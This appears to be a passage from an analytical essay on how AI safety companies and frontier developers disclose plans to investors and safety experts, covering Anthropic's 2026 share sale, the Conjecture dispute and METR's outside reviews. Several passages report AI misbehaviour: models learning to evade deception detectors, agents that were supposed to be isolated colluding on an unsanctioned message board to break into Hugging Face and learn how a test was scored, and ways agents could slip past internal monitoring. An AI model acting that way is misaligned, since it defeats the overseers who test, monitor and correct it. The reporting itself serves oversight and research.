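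Goodfire agreed that the simple version fails. It trained a detector to recognise when a model was making things up, then used the detector's scores as rewards in further training. It ran the detector on a frozen copy of the model, so that the model in training could more easily change the behaviour than hide it. After training on billions of tokens (fragments of text), the model made fewer things up and the detector still worked on it. This is good evidence that the damage is avoidable in at least one case. It is weaker evidence about deception, where a model that learned to hide would be much harder to catch. Goodfire's leaders acknowledged in The Cognitive Revolution that other researchers had found set-ups in which models learned to evade detection.

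McGrath also suggested using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for checking the result. He noted that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models store information, so if one fails to detect a problem in a model, others might fail too. In the interview, he said nobody should yet use these methods to train a frontier model. His colleague Dan Balsam, the chief technology officer, would not currently recommend them for making a model less deceptive.

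Balsam also gave a commercial reason for trusting Goodfire. The company sells safeguards that monitor models while customers use them, so making models impossible to monitor would destroy part of its own business. Founders who choose a safety business hope for this kind of incentive, but it covers only the problems that customers pay to detect. For example, a detector for false answers could keep selling well while the ability to find hidden aims got worse.

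Goodfire also gives up little by this restraint at present. Its contracts start at more than $1 million, and Balsam listed customers in the life sciences, finance and government, so it can do without selling these methods to frontier developers. Refusing would be harder if one of them offered a very large contract. Outsiders would have trouble judging the decision, because Goodfire does not publish everything it finds. McGrath gave commercial and safety reasons for withholding some findings, including wanting to be able to retreat if the work proves dangerous.

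### Whether customers will pay for bad news

A safety business removes the conflict only if customers would still pay when the product showed that a model should not be released. Encultured's doubt about education applies even more strongly here, because the developer would be paying for a test that mostly benefits the public.

In the earlier example, a company worth $1 trillion gains $5 billion by releasing a model early. Suppose again that a delay would remove a risk of disaster that has a 90% chance of being 0.01% and a 10% chance of being 1%. With a perfect test, the company would know which. Without it, the company releases the model, because the average risk is below the 0.5% at which its stockholders break even. If the test showed a 1% risk, the company would delay and its stockholders would be $5 billion better off. A 10% chance of that is worth $500 million, so a company that cared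 only about profit should be willing to pay up to that much for the test.

Now suppose the risk is 0.3% in the worse case. An early release would then cost society $60 billion on average but cost stockholders only $3 billion, which is less than they would gain. The company would release the model whatever the test result, so the test would be worth nothing to it. If a court or regulator might later see the result, the company would have a reason not to test at all. A tester that relies on a few such customers has a reason to sell them something they would like better.

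Products for businesses that use AI do better, because those businesses suffer many of the failures themselves. A bank that learns that an AI agent is mishandling its accounts can restrict the agent or switch to another model, and it has no $5 billion release to protect. Apollo's monitors for coding agents are an example. *The case for AGI safety products* calls monitoring the most promising safety product but says that nobody has yet verified this in practice. Security companies have a similar advantage when they find flaws that a customer can fix without abandoning the model. However, a bank that stops using a model doesn't keep it off the market, and a monitor that protects the bank may never check for the dangers that worry safety experts most.

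Insurers have their own money at stake, so they have a reason to look for problems even if the customer would prefer not to hear about them. They can charge more or refuse cover, but a developer can go without insurance unless the law or its own customers require it.

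## Showing plans to both groups

Once founders have chosen a business, they have to explain their plans to investors and safety experts. Suppose a start-up plans to build an AI agent that can do a week of programming without help. Investors want to know how many businesses would buy it, what the computing will cost, who else is building one, and what could wipe out their return. Safety experts want to know which research comes first, how capable the founders expect the agent to be in a year, and what test result would make them stop. The same prediction can matter to the two groups for different reasons. If the founders expect the agent to write most of the company's own code by next summer, investors will expect lower costs, while safety experts will want safeguards ready by then.

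One document could answer all of these questions, but founders rarely write it. An investor who reads three pages of stopping conditions may conclude that the founders will give up at the first sign of danger, while a safety expert who reads about a $200 billion market may conclude that nothing would make them stop. So founders tend to write two documents, which is fine if both describe the same company, and leave out of each whatever would put its readers off.

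### Reasons to withhold part of a plan, and how companies abuse them

A training method loses much of its value once a competitor can copy it, so investors who paid for it have a fair claim to secrecy. But executives can call almost anything a trade secret, including a failed safety test or the number of staff who work on safety. A useful test is whether the information would help a competitor build something. Learning that a model had hidden its aims in 3% of tests would not help a rival train a better one. The developer might lose customers over that result, which is a reason to tell them about it.

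A company may withhold technical detail because it would help people do harm. If a model can guide an amateur through making a virus, a full account of the test that showed this could serve as instructions. Safety researchers call such material an information hazard, or "infohazard", and some extend the term to ideas that would speed up AI development. This reason for withholding is easier to abuse than trade secrecy, because outsiders can't tell a dangerous research plan from a weak one if they can't see either. A company can address the suspicion that it is hiding a weak plan by showing the material to a few outsiders with no stake in the company.

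Securities law gives companies another reason to keep quiet. Before a company sells shares to the public in the United States, the law limits what it may say outside the prospectus to stir up demand. Rule 135 allows a notice limited to basic facts. Anthropic used the rule in June 2026 to announce that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The company said in the notice that it had not yet set a price or number of shares and was not offering any for sale.

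If the final prospectus is misleading, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares. Lawyers therefore have a reason to add warnings about risks, which make such a lawsuit harder to win, and to soften promises about safety, which buyers could sue over.

Executives can use these rules as an excuse to say nothing about safety. But the rules mainly restrict talk that promotes the shares, and a company can usually keep discussing its research. Within days of the June notice, for example, two Anthropic staff published a long warning about AI that improves itself.

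### The dispute over Conjecture

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in late 2021 as a for-profit alignment research company. In 2022 it raised about $10 million, mostly from commercial investors, including Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub, and Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The founders said a for-profit company could raise investment quickly and still leave them as much freedom as possible to expand their research.

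In July 2022 Conjecture published its infohazard policy. The policy kept projects separate, so staff might not know what their colleagues were working on, or even that some projects existed. Leahy, the chief executive, had access to everything. The company hoped others would adopt similar policies. It said several had praised the idea but none had publicly committed to it.

In June 2023 two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on a forum used by effective altruists, a movement the company recruited heavily from. They argued that Conjecture had no clear plan for balancing profit and safety, and that investors would expect impressive results and some control over the company. Its product at the time was Verbalize, a transcription tool with several established competitors. The critics argued that if Conjecture did find a good product, a competitor could copy it using a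 better model, and Conjecture would then have to train frontier models itself or pay the companies that did. They asked Conjecture to write down how it would serve both venture investors and safety researchers, and to let both groups review the plan.

They also questioned the company's honesty, relying on unnamed sources. They reported credible complaints from funders and worried that Leahy told each audience the story it would find most compelling. One safety researcher recalled him saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, although its main focus was safety. Other sources claimed that Conjecture had exaggerated its standing among safety researchers when it spoke to governments. The critics gave no further details because their sources had asked for confidentiality.

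Even if the researcher remembered the remark accurately, it does not show that Leahy deceived anyone. A company can be very interested in products and still care more about safety, and its investors may have known its priorities. One commenter, who had asked current and former Conjecture staff, believed that the investors understood the company's mission, but admitted not having talked to the investors themselves. Another thought it reasonable to assume that venture investors want profit. The investors' own account would be better evidence than anyone else's.

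Conjecture's leaders called the critique a "hit piece" and declined to answer it point by point. They objected, fairly, that nobody could respond properly to private conversations with the details removed. They also said that most of the material came from confidential discussions in August 2022 with a charitable fund and about 15 people who recommended grants. By their account, those discussions were a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone, and their openness in them had given them a reputation for secrecy. They offered to publish the discussions if the other participants agreed, to debate anyone, and to help write a questionnaire that every AI organisation would answer about its plans. They accepted that their research output had been weak and pointed out that they had already said so publicly.

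The critics replied that more than 90% of their post came from public information and their own judgement, and that the allegations of misrepresentation had not come from the August discussions. They had shown Conjecture a draft before publishing. After Conjecture responded, they softened the tone, removed a reference to one private conversation and cut some figures about growth plans.

Conjecture's infohazard policy made the dispute harder to settle. In late 2022 the company turned to "cognitive emulation", an attempt to build AI that reasons in human-like steps and stays within known limits. It withheld many details, and forum readers who asked about the approach's assumptions and a concrete research path had received no answer by the time of the critique. The critics suggested showing the hazardous parts to a small group of trusted researchers. But Conjecture believed it had already shared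 its strategy with such a group and that someone had leaked it. A company is unlikely to try this again unless the reviewers first agree on what they may say in public.

Safety experts could not rely on the policy either. As the critics understood it, Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it at any time.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to make its case to investors in a prospectus that safety experts could also read. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 69,800 words of the October 2026 prospectus are about risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. This length is poor evidence of candour, since lawyers have good reason to list everything. Chakravorti points out that one of the listed risks is that people may use Anthropic's own statements about AI's dangers against it in court.

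A safety expert would still find a lot of relevant material there. Nolan quotes a warning that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Anthropic also tells investors that its models increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to keep it under control. It adds that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover the damage from a catastrophe.

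Safety readers had heard this in stronger terms, including Amodei's own estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity. In September a researcher left Anthropic, accusing frontier developers of "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the chance of extinction above 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would turn this into a risk factor. Mowshowitz thought the lawyers mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. An investor might reasonably conclude that extinction was a remote possibility that the lawyers had insisted on including.

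The difference is greatest on self-improving AI. In the June warning, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that Claude now produced more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase (Fortune, 2026). Engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Favaro and Clark expected this to lead towards AI that designs and trains its own successors, and Anthropic urged an industry-wide pause. Four months later, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it did not develop such AI. He also concluded that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

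Anthropic could sincerely hold both positions, since a company may want everyone to stop and still want to be ahead if they won't. But someone who read only the June post could think Anthropic was trying to slow AI down, while someone who read only the prospectus could think it was trying to be the first to automate AI research.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is clear that the company may give up profit for its mission, but vague about how much. The cover describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation whose purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Experts told Ortutay that this leaves Anthropic wide leeway to decide how to measure the benefit to society. Google included "Don't be evil" in its 2004 prospectus, and the phrase did not bind the company. Investors can't put a price on a promise to be responsible, but they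 can put one on Anthropic's pledge of at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

The prospectus also describes a dispute in which Anthropic's principles had already put business at risk. The US government wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused because that would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could drive customers away however the case ended. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a broader warning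 that the company's safety positions could provoke disproportionate regulation.

This is good evidence that Anthropic will give something up for a principle. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic would delay a release, because restricting how one customer uses a model is different from keeping the model from everyone.

Anthropic's early statements were more cautious about racing. In a 2022 interview on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, Amodei argued that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art because safety research needed them, but that it should not race ahead, build bigger models than other organisations, or stir up excitement about giant models. The company followed this approach for a time. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic said it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research before releasing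 it to the public.

In its 2023 pitch to investors, by contrast, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Conjecture's leaders quoted the pitch in their reply to the critics, as an example of what they thought people should worry about instead. An investor who believed the prediction would want Anthropic to be one of those companies, and would probably not have guessed that its chief executive had spoken against racing ahead a year earlier.

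### The statement before the share sale

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of using its safety branding to court investors, employees and the public, and call it "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, lists three charges that the Center made alongside the statement:

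- Anthropic warns the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage.
- It weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its commitments to pause on its own.
- It lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. The signatories include the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Connor Leahy signed as Conjecture's former chief executive. Some signatories have their own AI businesses. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

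The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the range of its signatories as a strength, and that range does make the statement hard to dismiss as one faction's complaint. But people who want AI built faster and people who want it stopped are unlikely to agree on what a safe AI company would do, and the statement does not explain this. It accepts that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic markets itself as a safety company. An investor choosing which AI company to back would learn little from it about which is most dangerous.

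The first charge largely holds up, as anyone can check by comparing the June post with the prospectus. The lobbying charge is harder to judge. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic accuses Anthropic of opposing independent agencies and whistleblower protections while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. In October, someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to congressional offices.

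Two of Anthropic's executives had already answered similar criticism that month. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for regulation, asked why anyone should trust a company that circulated such a draft in secret. Amodei replied that the strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds frontier AI responsibly raises the standard for others, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). That answers the charge of hypocrisy only if other companies copy the safeguards and not mainly the speed.

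Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said legislators had asked to see the company's published proposals as a bill. He added that the draft left out some things the company wanted, partly because its ideas on pacing AI development were too new. This did not satisfy Mowshowitz (2026), who argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that legislators treat a draft bill as a request, so a company that circulates a weak one is telling them it would accept a weak law.

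Some of the pressure came from the investors' side. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause the sale until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. His office helps manage city workers' pensions. The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion. Buyers had over three weeks to read the prospectus but only a day to read the statement, so the sale shows more about their tolerance for the risks Anthropic described than about their opinion of its critics.

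### Selective disclosure by listed companies

A private company can generally tell one investor more than another, although it may not defraud either. Once its shares trade publicly in the United States, it must also follow Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2000 to stop companies from giving important news to favoured investors first.

Regulation FD, the US fair disclosure rule, applies when senior executives, or staff who regularly deal with investors, share material nonpublic information with brokers, fund managers and other market professionals, or with stockholders who seem likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is deliberate, the company must tell the public at the same time. If it is accidental, the company must tell the public promptly, within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later.

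Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For events that may never happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how large its effect would be. Even a 5% chance that a developer will have to withhold its next flagship model could therefore be material.

Regulation FD does not stop a company from showing confidential plans to safety experts. It usually does not cover a reviewer at a university or nonprofit unless she owns shares and might trade them. Even a large stockholder may see the plans if he expressly agrees to keep them confidential. An executive who cites the rule to refuse all outside review is misreading it or making an excuse.

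A reviewer who signs such an agreement should not trade the shares or tip off anyone else who might, because that could be insider trading. The agreement should say so explicitly. In *SEC v. Cuban* (2009), a trial judge dismissed an insider-trading case, ruling that a promise to keep information confidential was not a promise not to trade on it. An appeals court revived the case, but a clear ban on trading avoids a dispute over what the reviewer promised.

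Confidentiality does more harm if the reviewer discovers something dangerous. A company cannot use a confidentiality agreement to stop her from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the regulator. Building a dangerous model is not in itself a breach, but there might be one if the company had told investors that the model was safe. Otherwise, she needs an agreement that specifies whom she may warn, and she has the most bargaining power before she signs.

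The regulation also means that if a reviewer's findings are likely to delay a model, the company can't quietly reassure its biggest stockholders first. It has to keep the findings among people who have agreed to confidentiality, or tell everyone at once.

### A disclosure procedure

The following procedure combines elements of these cases and rules, and no single law or company prescribes it. A start-up could document it in a few pages, but a listed company would need a securities lawyer for most of the steps.

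1. **Write a common core text.** Investors and safety experts receive it in identical words. It describes what the company will build, what it will spend on safety, which results would make it delay or stop, and who decides. It should include the facts that each group would least like to hear. If Conjecture's founders did put safety ahead of products, their core text would have told investors so. Anthropic's would have put its call for an industry-wide pause next to its plan to continue without one. Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the costs its products could impose on other people, and the core text is a natural place for a short version.

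2. **Justify everything left out.** For each item, someone writes down what a competitor could build with it, what harm an attacker could do with it, or which securities rule applies. A person who did not write the plan approves the reason. If nobody can give a specific one, the item goes into the core text.

3. **Put sensitive safety information in a confidential technical annex.** This contains the research plans, dated forecasts of what the models will be able to do, known failures, and the exact thresholds for stopping. Its readers sign an agreement that covers confidentiality, trading, and what they may publish or report.

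4. **Put the business case in a financial annex.** This covers the market, costs, competitors and cash, and also the price of each safety promise, such as the revenue the company would lose in a three-month delay. A listed company can give material information to selected investors only if they agree to confidentiality. Otherwise it must publish it.

5. **Share the consequences of what stays secret.** Investors don't need to know how a dangerous test works. But if the technical annex gives the next model a 20% chance of failing it, they need to know that a delay is a serious possibility. If the financial annex assumes a release in June, the safety experts need to know that too. A listed company would have its lawyer decide whether either fact must be public.

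6. **Check for surprises.** An investor and a safety expert each read the core text and their own annex. They then write down what they think the company has told the other group about what it will research, what it will publish, when it will release a model, how much it will spend on safety, and whether it would slow down. Someone who has seen both annexes marks the answers. Wherever a reader guessed badly, the founders rewrite the core text. The check can't catch founders who mislead both groups in the same way, so it does not replace testing the claims themselves.

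7. **Repeat the check when plans change.** Both groups get the new core text on the same day, with the changes marked. A company that drops a safety promise should say so at the top, since quiet changes were among the critics' main complaints about Anthropic.

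## Getting outside experts to review safety plans

A company can tell investors and safety experts the same thing and still be wrong, so someone from outside has to compare its claims with its records. Several frontier developers now allow such reviews, but they decide much of how the reviews work and can therefore weaken a review without refusing it.

METR's work at Anthropic in autumn 2026 is an unusually well-documented example. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses frontier models. While Anthropic was preparing its share sale, it invited METR to investigate whether the company's AI research was speeding up and how much of the speedup came from AI itself.

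### Choosing and paying the reviewer

A company that chooses its own reviewer has a reason to pick a lenient one, and the reviewer may be lenient in the hope of being invited back. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have a conflict of interest.

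Other critics object to some evaluators' closeness to effective altruism, the movement from which Conjecture recruited, as Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Few people who can assess a frontier model are independent of everyone who builds or criticises one, so a company probably won't find a reviewer whom everyone trusts. It can instead use several reviewers with different connections, and let its investors and its safety critics each name one. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), but it chose all of its evaluators itself.

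Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Refusing payment removes the pressure to please a paying client, but METR still depends on companies for access. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

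Companies can also offer reviewers jobs. One member of METR's team had discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague with no such conflict of interest checked that person's work. A stricter rule would bar reviewers from joining the company for a year or two after a review, though it might discourage people with the rarest skills from becoming reviewers.

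Relying on donations also limits how much a reviewer can do. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work. Companies could pay for more review without choosing the reviewers if each put money into a common fund and someone else made the appointments.

### What METR saw and how it reached its estimate

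Between 12 August and 29 October, METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staffing and AI use. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the access exceeded METR's expectations, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's records of what they could do.

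Scores for the unreleased models still made a lasting acceleration look more likely. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR also learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees, which matters because a model can help build its successor long before any customer uses it.

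METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. These tasks have a clear goal and a result that a computer can grade. Most of the team agreed with the estimate, but METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not have been surprising.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its progress or its models were less tuned to the tests than its competitors'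 models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change.

An outside reviewer is particularly useful for choosing between figures that measure different things. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail. A company that wanted to impress investors could quote the 12-times figure without saying anything false.

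### The August risk report

METR also checked Anthropic's earlier public claim that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic made this claim in its August 2026 risk report, a written account of the dangers its models pose and the safeguards in place.

METR had read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

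METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. Chan and Huamani quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring." The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate, so it was not false, but it omitted the company's own doubt about whether it had crossed the threshold. Nobody could have discovered this omission from the public version alone.

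Anthropic did not immediately comment to Chan and Huamani. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder in charge of its Responsible Scaling Policy, then wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though it based this on what it expected from future models.

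METR's main estimate was not an especially hard test of its independence, because Amodei had already warned in September that AI was helping to build its successors. METR (2026) faced a better test in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic report. That report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, and relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It accepted the report's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, but said that Anthropic's own evidence did not establish it.

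Anthropic then planned changes to the report. METR published one review of the original version and another of the expected changes, and recommended that people read the first. If a reviewer published only a review of the revised version, a company could submit a weak draft, fix whatever the reviewer noticed, and publish the result with a favourable review, without the public learning how reliable the company's reasoning was before the reviewer helped.

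### Who may redact the findings

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's November assessment without METR's consent. METR could disclose any removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

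METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic had removed key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in its algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it. Mowshowitz thought METR was implying that it had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be right, but METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

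The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would probably help a competitor build something, because they could show it where to put its researchers. Details of bottlenecks would probably help too. But bottlenecks might also stop the acceleration from compounding. METR reported that it had found none holding Anthropic back, and the public can't check the analysis behind that finding. The same redaction can therefore protect Anthropic from its rivals and from people who would use the evidence to demand a slowdown.

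It is unclear what would have served Anthropic's interests. Two weeks before its shares began trading, strong evidence of faster progress might have attracted investors but also alarmed regulators. This makes the commercial explanation more believable, because a company that only wanted to look good to buyers had some reason to publish more.

A company's motives are easier to judge when we know who it will show the evidence to. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, asked Anthropic for the full assessment. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR and that the missing information was commercially sensitive. White also said that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

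In his reply, Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He also wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. Competition alone would be a less convincing reason for refusing the committee than for refusing the public, because Members of Parliament do not build AI models. But Anthropic could still fear a leak, so refusing a confidential copy would not prove that it was protecting itself from scrutiny.

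The subject of a review also affects how much a company needs to hide. In spring 2026 METR examined the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. According to METR, the companies could decide which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Anthropic's much heavier redactions in November fit its explanation reasonably well, since the speed of research is closer to a trade secret than a misaligned agent's behaviour is.

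Several rules would make redactions harder to abuse:

- The reviewer says whether each one hides evidence that made the danger look greater or smaller.
- A second outsider, whom the company cannot dismiss, sees the full text and decides disputed cases.
- Each redaction expires on a fixed date unless the company justifies it again. If research really is moving twice as fast, its secrets should also go out of date sooner.

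A company can avoid the need for redactions by limiting what the reviewer studies. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. Yet Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power among three things that the public should be able to follow. The total might be sensitive, but safety experts could learn a good deal about the company's priorities from the share that goes to safety, while a rival could learn little from it about how to train a model.

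A company can also leave evidence out of its report from the start. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and that METR did not assess whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A reviewer should therefore agree with the company in writing on the questions before work begins, and publish any questions the company later withdraws.

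### Evaluators who work inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. The evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods and finished models. Sam Altman also supported the idea. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the power to require redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

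An evaluator who visits for a few weeks has to know what to ask for, while someone who works on site can notice that a team has stopped running a test, or that a model already in daily use has never been fully assessed. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as the company does. Its conditions for evaluators include expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which means they can't own shares in the company or depend on it financially.

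Working closely with the staff also makes it harder for evaluators to criticise them. A company could rotate evaluators every six months, but it would lose people just as they became useful. It could also let evaluators report to their own organisation without going through the managers they assess. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. A repeatable test lets a new evaluator check the work of one who may have become too friendly with the staff.

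Amodei compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges thinks the comparison is misleading because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can order the bank to change its behaviour, and the bank can't remove her. Anthropic's evaluators have more access than most outsiders, but that access depends on the company's permission.

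### Reviews after an incident

METR also investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

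A company has less control over a review that follows an incident, because the incident determines what reviewers investigate and the victim may have its own records. Refusing to cooperate would also look bad. At Anthropic, METR had to estimate a rate of progress from data that could be interpreted in several ways, whereas at OpenAI it could investigate what particular agents had done. But a review after an incident is too late to prevent it, and a review that focuses narrowly on one break-in may miss the weakness that leads to the next.

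METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, later spent three weeks testing how well OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid the monitoring system as it existed in July. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the working system, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR had not verified this. A company would rather announce a fix than pay for another inspection. Reviewers can agree with the company beforehand that they will return to check the repairs, and that the company will answer each finding in writing by a fixed date, either accepting it or explaining publicly why not.

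### What gives an investor's review its force

Investors do their own review, called due diligence, before they put money into a company. Suppose a venture investor is considering investing $10 million in a start-up. She reads its accounts and contracts, calls some of its customers, and pays a lawyer to check that it owns its software. If the founders won't show her something important, she can decline to invest. If she finds a problem, she can ask for a lower price or require them to fix it first. The founders usually also promise in the contract that what they told her is true, and may have to compensate her if it isn't.

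She doesn't need the right to publish anything, because she can protect herself by walking away. But if a safety reviewer walks away, the company can still release the model, so her leaving protects nobody. The reviewer's work is also meant to protect the public, who cannot see the company's records or decide whether it releases the model.

Due diligence works less well when many investors want to buy into the same company, because an investor who asks too many questions may lose her place to one who asks none. The people who bought Anthropic's shares in November could read a long prospectus, but few could have made seeing METR's missing evidence a condition of buying. Similarly, a safety reviewer who is easy to replace may lose the work by asking too many questions.

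### Giving a safety reviewer comparable power

The simplest power is a right to publish, which METR largely had. It controlled its methods and conclusions, and its assessment came out a week after its work at Anthropic ended. Journalists reported it, and within a month a parliamentary committee was asking for the rest. But publication works only if someone else acts on it. Customers may not care, and legislators may take years. The agreement should fix a publication date in advance so that the company can't delay bad news until after a release or a share sale.

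How much evidence the reviewer can publish matters too. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI has no settled safety standards to audit against. An accountant can report that a company followed the accounting rules, and readers know roughly what that means. But there is no agreed way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and training may teach a model to do well on existing tests. If this is right, a reviewer's approval is worth much less without the evidence, because other experts need to see how she reached her conclusion.

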